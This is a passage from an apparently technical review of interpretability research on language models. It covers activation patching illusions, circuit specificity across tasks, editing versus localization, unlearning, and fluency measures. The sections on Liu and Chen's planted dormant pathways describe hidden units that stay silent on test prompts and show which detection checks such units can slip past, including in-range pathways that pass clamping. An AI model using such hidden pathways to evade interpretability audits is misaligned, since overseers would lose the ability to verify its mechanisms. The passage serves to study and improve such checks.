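| Class B, example 2, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the decision to A, as predicted. The edit to example 2 works through unit 1, which the model also uses for natural members of class A. The edit to example 1 works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. When the researchers moved that edited activation back into the natural region for class A, unit 3 became inactive and the decision no longer changed.

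Whether this matters depends on what the researcher claims. Unit 3 is no problem if the claim is only that the edit controls the output, but the result for example 1 is not evidence that the model normally recognises class A this way. A departure can also look harmless on the tested prompts but change the answer in another context. Grant and colleagues conclude that they have no principled way to identify harmful departures for every claim.

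### A direction made from two unused ones

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching a single direction can activate a hidden pathway. The operation replaces only the part of prompt B's activation that lies along a direction v of length 1:

h_B′ = h_B + (h_A · v − h_B · v) v

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts A and B but has no effect on later layers, so it is *disconnected*. The second would affect later layers, but it is 0 on every natural prompt, so it is *dormant*. Let the activations on A and B be h_A = (−2, 0) and h_B = (2, 0).

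Patching the first coordinate gives (−2, 0), which makes no difference to later layers. Patching the second replaces 0 with 0. But if v points halfway between them, v = (0.71, 0.71), then h_A · v = −1.41 and h_B · v = 1.41, so

h_B′ = (2, 0) − 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, −2)

The patch has turned a difference that has no effect on later layers into a value of −2 in the coordinate that affects them. If −2 happens to make prompt A's answer more likely, the patched site will appear to store the relevant information.

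MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the order of the two names in the IOI task. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the neurons of that layer's MLP block, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute much to the circuit. The table gives the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its normal value. A fall of more than 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

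| What they patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that the block's output ignores, and patching the whole block slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, the effect survived both checks. (No direction there is invisible to every later component, so the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if the name movers' queries ignored it.)

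Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on an MLP block with random weights in the same position, and its effect was even stronger. Since a random block has learned nothing about names, the effect seems to depend on the block's position between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. They therefore expect most MLP blocks between two communicating components to contain such a direction, and they recommend searching the residual stream instead.

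### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions will be common in MLP blocks but reject the label. They think the directions reflect how a network represents information.

Much of the argument concerns a tiny network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals the input. The third value carries x to the output, because the second is normally 0. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied the third value, even though the patch leaves that value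 unchanged.

Removing the disconnected part of a direction was supposed to reveal whether the direction works through the wrong mechanism. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third value, the obvious explanation, and found that only 20% of its effect remained, so the test would reject it too. Their figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If you rescale it to length 1, both the third value and the disputed direction keep their full effect. Without rescaling, the disputed direction keeps 40%, more than the third value, so the test can't pick out the obvious explanation in this network either way.

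Makelov and colleagues had already noted that rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the disputed direction look like the real carrier of x. They reply that a real transformer has meaningful boundaries, such as the one between an MLP block and the residual stream. They also consider another interpretation of the IOI result, in which the MLP block contains two genuine signals that normally cancel and the patch changes only one. They think this is unlikely because it would have to be true of almost every block between two communicating components.

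Wu and colleagues also question Makelov and colleagues' experiments. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues would count as a failure to find anything. When they reran the experiment, patching changed the name in about 4% of cases in the MLP neurons and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components carry the signal, so changing one will rarely change the answer. In their factual recall experiment, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other fact.

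The IOI example would not have misled a researcher who required the answer to change. But circuit researchers normally accept partial effects as evidence, and the random block shows that an effect of this size doesn't require any learned role.

### Pathways planted on purpose

The dispute is hard to settle in an ordinary model because nobody knows for certain which mechanism produced an answer. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways themselves. They used two tasks and four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the agreement task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the gender task, it chooses "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

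Each planted unit reads the input of a later MLP block along a direction u:

a = max(0, u · x − b)

The threshold b is higher than u · x on any of the benchmark prompts, so the unit is always silent on them and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes x past the threshold turns the unit on. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

- **Silent:** new units that write directly towards particular output tokens, in many cases the two answers.
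- **Hijack:** the planted units drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- **Distributed:** they drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** they drive 128 existing neurons but never push any of them outside its natural range.

In the in-range version, only the combination of values is unnatural. For example, two neurons might each range from 0 to 10 but never both exceed 5 at the same time. A state with both at 9 is then abnormal, even though 9 is within each neuron's normal range.

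Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway. Each one edited the residual stream by patching whole activations, adding scaled average differences or using DAS. When an intervention produced the intended answer, they switched off the planted units and checked whether the answer changed back. If it did, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

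### Distance fails, clamping partly works

An obvious way to catch such cases is to measure how far the edited activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen compared this with a test of what happens further downstream, which they call *hidden-pathway contribution*:

1. Record each later MLP neuron's range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
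2. Repeat the intervention with every one of those neurons clamped to its range.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference in favour of the answer disappears, and divide by the typical logit difference on natural prompts.

If the logit difference falls from 5 to 1 and is typically 4, the score is 1. A departure that does not affect later neurons scores 0, because there is nothing to clamp.

Another version first moves each layer's activation towards natural combinations, using the main directions of variation among its 30 nearest natural neighbours, and then clamps. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

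| Planted pathway | Distance from local natural activations | Clamping to natural ranges | Natural combinations, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations does not identify the wrong-mechanism successes. On the gender task, it scored 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing for every model, because these successes were closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one. A researcher who discarded the most distant interventions would therefore lose good evidence.

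Clamping works well when single neurons leave their ranges, but Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check, because clamping removes exactly the kind of activity they planted. The in-range pathways are more informative, and on these clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it scored 0.94 for agreement but 0.54 for gender. When they restored natural combinations first, the scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen. For gender, the score was still only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

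The averages are more reliable than any single configuration. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the score for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### Searches that find the shortcut

DAS is especially likely to use a hidden pathway because it searches for any direction that produces the desired answer. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. On the agreement task, the share was lowest in GPT-2 (0.2% to 7%) and highest in Qwen (47% to 76%).

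Another search excluded the 32 main directions of variation in the activation and the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. This search should fail if those directions contain the genuine signal. On the gender task, it still changed 8% to 26% of the answers, and 76% to 100% of those changes relied mainly on the planted pathways.

In GPT-2, at least 98.5% of DAS's gender successes relied on the three pathways. Penalising DAS for unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share to under 5% and lowered the overall success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix the problem in the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on these pathways.

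### The check on unmodified models

Planted pathways can't show how often natural ones occur, so Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the four models without planted units, and added the IOI task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted a success as suspicious if its score was above 1, meaning clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference.

With whole-activation patching, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious for any model and task. The restricted search produced no suspicious successes in GPT-2 or Pythia. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded 2,232 times when it excluded only the DAS direction and one main direction of variation. These successes probably used parts of the genuine signal outside the excluded directions.

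In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on agreement were suspicious when the search excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 when it excluded four, or about 30% in each case. On gender, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, and on IOI there were none. All the suspicious cases came from edits at the last token in layer 20 that pushed normally active neurons outside their ranges. Liu and Chen call them only *candidates*, because they don't know the true mechanism, and later layers may react to the clamping in ways that exaggerate the effect.

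The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways in which single neurons leave their ranges. In the models with planted units, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes of that kind, but at most 2.6% when the pathway stayed in range. An unmodified model could therefore always rely on unnatural combinations of in-range activations and still pass. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another position. In the two largest models, it checked only every second layer.

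The results also do not settle the dispute about MLP blocks. The disputed directions are among the neurons inside those blocks, but Liu and Chen edited the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that they consider genuine.

### Does the problem apply to removing a signal?

Liu and Chen tested only substitutions, where the expected result is a particular new answer. Random damage rarely produces that answer, so getting it is fairly good evidence for the expected mechanism when a researcher copies a whole activation. It is much weaker evidence when the researcher used gradient descent to find a direction that produces that answer.

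When researchers remove a signal, they usually predict only that the model will do worse, which many kinds of disruption can cause. An off-distribution state can therefore make a component look necessary even when no hidden pathway mimics the right mechanism. Spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later layers false information, is enough to produce this result.

Makelov and colleagues' construction also depends on changing one direction and leaving the rest of the activation alone. Replacing a component's whole output avoids the problem. In the two-coordinate example, setting (2, 0) to (0, 0) leaves the dormant coordinate at its natural value. Deleting only the part along (0.71, 0.71) gives (1, −1), which activates the dormant coordinate, so deleting a direction can cause the same problem as patching it. The risk should be lower for directions from ordinary probes, because a coordinate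 that never varies can't help a probe make predictions.

Makelov and colleagues found a related effect in GPT-2 XL when they studied ROME, a method that changes a fact in a model's output by editing one matrix in an MLP block. In the middle layers, the formula for deleting a direction closely approximates ROME's edits if the vector v can have any length. The edit made the model produce the new fact, but had almost no effect without the disconnected part of v. An edit that looks like a deletion can therefore insert an answer, and its success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the original fact.

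*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even without a hidden pathway, the measured effect of patching a component includes an interaction with the rest of the model as well as the component's own effect. This interaction can be larger the further the patched activations are from the normal ones, and it is zero if the output responds linearly to the activations.

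Tests of sufficiency are closer to substitution, because the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit and expects the model to still answer correctly. If the replacements are Li and Janson's optimal constants, a pathway the model does not normally use could produce that answer. Liu and Chen's clamping test could be adapted to check for this, since it can compare the result with natural runs that give the same answer. After a successful removal, the model may no longer give a clear answer, and there may be no natural runs to compare it with.

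## Does cutting one task's circuit leave other tasks intact?

Even when an ablation works through the intended mechanism, it can reveal little about the task if the model needs the ablated units for everything it does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested for this by finding circuits for six tasks in five models, then ablating each circuit while the model did each of the other tasks. They measured both specificity and *consistency*, which is whether the same units matter on different examples of one task.

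The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logical expressions (Boolean Logic), IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a short passage (CopyColors), and multiple-choice science exam questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

### From single prompts to a task circuit

Li and Subramani built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, so they used two fast methods to estimate how much each unit matters. EAP-IG is a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the prompt and a counterfactual input. RelP uses a single gradient, calculated as if the attention weights and the normalisation scale were fixed. The units were either components (234 to 1,188 per model) or single neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000 per model).

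They combined the prompts in three steps:

1. For each prompt, keep the 10% of units with the highest scores.
2. Put a unit in the task's circuit if at least half of the prompts selected it.
3. Calculate *reuse*, the average share of a prompt's own units that are also in the task's circuit.

Suppose the units selected for four prompts are {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, B} and {A, D}. A is in all four sets and B is in half of them, so the task's circuit is {A, B}. This circuit contains 100%, 50%, 100% and 50% of the units in the four sets, so the reuse is the average, 75%.

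The researchers then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. The control was a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They calculated two scores:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = fall from ablating the task's own circuit − average fall from ablating the other tasks' circuits

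For example, suppose a model normally gets 80% of additions right, 60% with the control set ablated and 20% with the addition circuit ablated. The necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5. Suppose also that ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits in turn leaves accuracy on addition at 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Accuracy then falls by 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 points, or 60 on average. Ablating the addition circuit also lowers it by 60 points, so the specificity gap is zero. The addition circuit passes the test of necessity, but ablating any other task's circuit harms addition about as much.

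### Components recur, neurons are specific

The results for real component circuits were much like this example. The table gives averages over models and tasks, except for reuse, which is a median. The figures in brackets come from repeating the experiment with mean ablation.

| Circuit made of | Scored with | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 (0.59) | 0.7 (1.6) |
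| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 (0.14) | 5.4 (6.9) |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 (0.49) | 29.4 (36.1) |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 (0.45) | 26.8 (30.7) |

Component circuits vary little from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit harms a task almost as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits are far more specific to their task, but they contain only about 4% of the neurons that matter on a typical prompt.

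The overlap between circuits explains most of the difference. Li and Subramani measured it with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For component circuits found with EAP-IG, the index averaged 0.56 across pairs of different tasks. In the Gemma models it ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, with identical circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI. For neuron circuits it was at most 0.19, except between the two ARC tasks, where it ranged from 0.35 to 0.56.

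The two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, often selected different units for the same task. Their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36, and their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Switching from EAP-IG to RelP changed a component circuit more than switching tasks did. The contrast between components and neurons appears with both methods, so it is more trustworthy than any claim about which components a circuit contains.

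The size of the component circuits also matters. EAP-IG gives MLP blocks very high scores, and the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks in Llama 3.2 3B and 24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Zeroing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin any task, so a gap near zero is unsurprising for these circuits. They also leave too few MLP blocks for a control with the same mix of components, which makes their necessity scores hard to interpret. With only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models, but from 5% upwards the gap was close to zero almost everywhere.

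### IOI, Boolean Logic and addition

IOI was one of three tasks that departed from the general pattern, as ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged. An experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that recur across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, leaving the model almost no chance of producing it. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, whereas the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, a circuit built from what most prompts share would leave out the components that pick out the name.

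Boolean Logic had low necessity for both components and neurons. The models answered only 57% to 88% of these questions correctly, and guessing gives 50%, so ablation could not lower accuracy much.

Only addition had components that were clearly specific to it. For each pair of tasks, the researchers took the components selected on every prompt and separated those in both circuits from those in only one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the components found only in a task's own circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

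### Features behave like neurons

Li and Subramani found that feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neuron circuits, although features might be expected to be both consistent and specific because each is supposed to have one meaning. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition. Components had at least 91% reuse on every task. The clearest advantage of features was their smaller circuits, which averaged 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons for neuron circuits.

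These ablations left the autoencoders' reconstruction error in place, so the model could still use any information in it. The error made up 6% to 53% of the variation in the activations, depending on the layer.

How much an ablation harms other tasks also depends on which task's circuit is cut. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated groups of features for facts about countries, and accuracy on other prompts, including other facts about countries, mostly stayed at or near 100%. Ablating the groups for changing the form of verbs lowered accuracy across tasks, to between 62% and 73% in the worst cases.

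### Why do the circuits overlap?

One explanation is that all the tasks need some of the same general-purpose components. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Of the three attention heads, one gave 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, where many heads attend by default. Another gave 74% to the body of the prompt, much of it to task-relevant tokens such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. A head like this could be useful for almost any question about a text.

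Another explanation is that components are too coarse a unit. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block while using entirely different neurons in it. Specificity rises sharply from components to neurons, which supports this explanation. The rise also fits the first explanation, since a block could contain both general machinery and neurons for particular tasks.

Two tasks' circuits may overlap because the model uses the same algorithm for both. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argue for this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared IOI with a task in which the model must name the colour of one of several objects described earlier. In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found that circuits for similar string-editing operations overlap, and that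 combining them can produce a circuit for a more complex operation.

Li and Subramani object that a shared component might be one that every task needs. Their own circuits for addition and for science questions overlap, although these tasks have no obvious algorithm in common. Their objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues, who counted attention heads. The components shared by all six of Li and Subramani's tasks were mostly MLP blocks, and only three of the 672 heads in Llama 3.2 3B were in every circuit. If two tasks that retrieve a word from the prompt depend on the same heads, and addition does not, a shared algorithm is a good explanation. Ablating those heads during an unrelated task would test this explanation. Successfully combining circuits is also better evidence than overlap, because the combined circuit has to work.

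### Finding a fact and changing it

A related problem is that the weights where an experiment located a behaviour may not be the right ones to edit when changing that behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found this to be true for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

They located each fact by causal tracing, in which researchers add noise to the subject and then restore a few layers at a time. Each layer's score is the share of the lost probability that returns:

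tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (normal − noised)

For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised the noisy probability to 0.462, the tracing effect for those layers would be (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

Hase and colleagues ran causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. They then used the editing method ROME to replace each fact with a false one, and compared the edit's success at each layer with the tracing effect there. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

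ROME succeeded so often that there was little variation for the tracing effect to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. They also tried other editing goals, such as erasing a fact. Tracing was most informative when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noised subject, which closely matches what tracing measures. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

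A layer that never held the old fact can still write a new answer into the residual stream, where later layers will read it. Replacing an answer therefore doesn't require finding where the model stored the old one.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location in the network. In their example, the best edits at random locations could produce the desired behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is thus very weak evidence that the edited location normally produces the behaviour.

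Whether the layers where a fact is located are also the best layers to edit seems to depend on the model too. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, edits worked well over a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was only 0.33. Three ways of locating facts agreed closely in both models, so a poor localisation method is unlikely to explain the difference.

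Where a model is edited may matter more when the aim is to erase knowledge permanently. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the MLP blocks that look up a fact instead of the later components that turn it into an answer. If an edit leaves the fact in the residual stream, someone might find another way to extract it.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing where a model stores information helps to erase it. They continued training two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on invented people's personal details. To control where the models stored these details, they divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details, but they mostly changed the weights imprecisely, and attacks could bring the information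 back. A simple unlearning method that was given the correct weights erased the details thoroughly and resisted these attacks.

This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit changed the answer, not whether it removed the old fact. But the LACUNA models store the details in one known set of weights because their training forced them to, and an ordinary model may have no such set.

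### Training models with sparser circuits

If ordinary training produces overlapping circuits, researchers can try to train models with separate ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

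They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks while holding everything outside the circuit at its mean value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit that chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string needs 12 nodes and 9 connections. Holding a circuit's nodes at their means severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

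The way one circuit works also suggested a mistake that the full model would make. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. They also found that nodes in the more complex circuits still take part in other tasks, though much less than in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) nevertheless found that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

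Drori (2026) reproduced the main results on ordinary English, but argues in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that the search can create a circuit the model doesn't use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this task with over 95% accuracy. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

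In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only prompts that named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts. Drori replaced the excluded nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their mean values, but acknowledges that using means might have given more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the search method rather than against training with sparse weights.

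### Giving a capability its own units

A model normally learns by adjusting all its weights a little in response to each piece of text. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these adjustments so that chosen text mainly changed chosen units, which they could delete after training.

In a model with 700 million parameters, researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Zeroing those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to bioweapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the cut was not specific at first. The researchers then trained the model briefly on web text to repair the damage, and on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterward, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on biology but only 0.03 above it on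 web text. The increase on biology was nearly as large when the 20 routed tokens were left out of the measurement, so the neurons had evidently held related knowledge as well.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to confine memorised text to certain neurons, with worse results. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even with those neurons intact. Removing them did more harm to its general predictions the longer the model had trained, apparently because the rest of the network had come to depend on them.

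Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) address this dependence in *Beyond Data Filtering*. As before, training on text about the unwanted subject updates only the dedicated units, but the model trains on some of the other text with those units set to zero. The rest of the network thus learns to work without them, and zeroing them later recreates a condition the model was trained under.

Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. After they ablated these heads and neurons, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained without those articles, when compared at equal loss on other subjects. One reason is that articles on other subjects contain some biology, which stays in the training data when only whole biology articles are removed. The ablated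 model needed 350 steps of further training to recover its knowledge of biology, compared with 50 for a model treated with a standard unlearning method.

Reaching the same loss on general subjects would take 5% or 6% more computation. Predictions about medicine, chemistry and the environment also got somewhat worse, more so than when the researchers removed only the biology articles from the training data. Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, and their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. Anyone using the method also has to choose which capability to isolate before training begins.

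## What does switching off a circuit cost in fluency and general ability?

Shilov and colleagues measured the side effects of removing biology from a model by its loss on other subjects, and many ablation studies also rely on loss. But a model can keep a low average loss and still write badly or fail at problems it used to solve. Other measures also miss some kinds of damage, so the same ablation can look harmless or ruinous depending on the measure.

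### Four common measures

- **Perplexity on ordinary text.** Researchers run the ablated model on text that people wrote, such as Wikipedia articles, and calculate how well it predicts each token. Some report the *loss added*, which is the ablated model's average loss minus the normal model's. A loss added of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 10.5%.
- **Perplexity of the model's own output.** The ablated model writes a text, and researchers calculate the perplexity of that text under a second, unaltered model.
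- **Judge ratings.** Another language model rates the fluency of the text, often on a scale from 0 to 2.
- **Benchmarks.** The ablated model takes a standard test such as MMLU, whose questions have four possible answers.

Perplexity on ordinary text measures how well the ablated model predicts text it didn't write. When Li and colleagues cut 12 connections in GPT-2 small to reduce toxicity, this perplexity rose by only 1.6%, but that doesn't guarantee that the model's own sentences still made sense. A large rise can also be harmless. In the study of demographic bias, perplexity rose by 30% on average, mostly because of untidy formatting.

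### Repetitive text can score best

Scoring the text that the ablated model writes seems like a good way to fill this gap. However, perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and a text can be predictable because it repeats itself. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, examined this problem in four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They made the models write about a concept, such as carrots, by prompting, fine-tuning or steering. These methods add a concept instead of ablating a circuit, but researchers use the same fluency measures for both. The table gives the perplexity of five sample texts under a separate model with 13 billion parameters:

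| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The worst text has the lowest perplexity because, once the phrase has appeared, the second model can predict each repetition by copying, so repetitions add very little loss. The question in the last row is good English, but its wording is unusual and it is too short to provide much context.

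Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was zero. A much simpler measure, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words (the type-token ratio), had a correlation of 0.81. Repetition lowers this ratio. "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot" has three different words out of six, a ratio of 0.5, and repeating the whole phrase ten times gives 0.05. Macocco and colleagues warn that the ratio might miss damage subtler than repetition.

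They also checked the judge against their own ratings of about 1,200 texts. The fluency scores matched in 1,004 cases, and one side gave a 0 and the other a 2 in only 15. But the judge is instructed to ignore relevance and informativeness, so a fluent wrong answer can get the top fluency score.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) suggests why content can change without harming fluency. Shafran and Geva added concept vectors and random vectors to the activations of four models. When the average fluency rating stayed above 80% of the maximum, about 94.5% of the probability added by the edits went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. The edits therefore mostly raised the probability of continuations that were already plausible.

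### A benchmark can hit the floor

On a test with four answer choices per question, a model that guesses gets about 25% right. Once an ablation has reduced the model to guessing, further damage barely affects its score.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, provide an extreme example. They studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model rather than a pure transformer. Six of its 24 layers use ordinary attention. The other 18 use linear attention, which updates a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. The researchers skipped every layer of one kind and compared this with skipping the same number of random layers:

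| Layers skipped | Average score on five benchmarks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 7.6 |
| All 18 with linear attention | 20.2% | 268,337 |
| 18 at random | 19.9% | 1,748,920 |
| All 6 with ordinary attention | 21.0% | 625 |
| 6 at random | 20.6% | 41,154 |

The four damaged versions have almost the same benchmark scores, but their perplexities differ by a factor of up to 2,800. A perplexity of 268,337 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 268,000. Skipping the ordinary attention layers led to a slightly lower MMLU score than skipping the linear ones (21.4% compared with 25.0%), although it also led to a perplexity more than 400 times lower.

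The perplexity figures don't isolate the effect of linear attention, because skipping a layer also removes its MLP block. Borobia and colleagues' suggestion that removing the six attention layers does less damage than removing six arbitrary ones depends on one of their five random trials, which included the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four trials averaged 350, so on average they did less damage than removing the attention layers.

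Pure transformers can be just as fragile. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, which uses only ordinary attention, skipping six random layers multiplied perplexity by about 640,000.

### Reasoning can fail while perplexity barely moves

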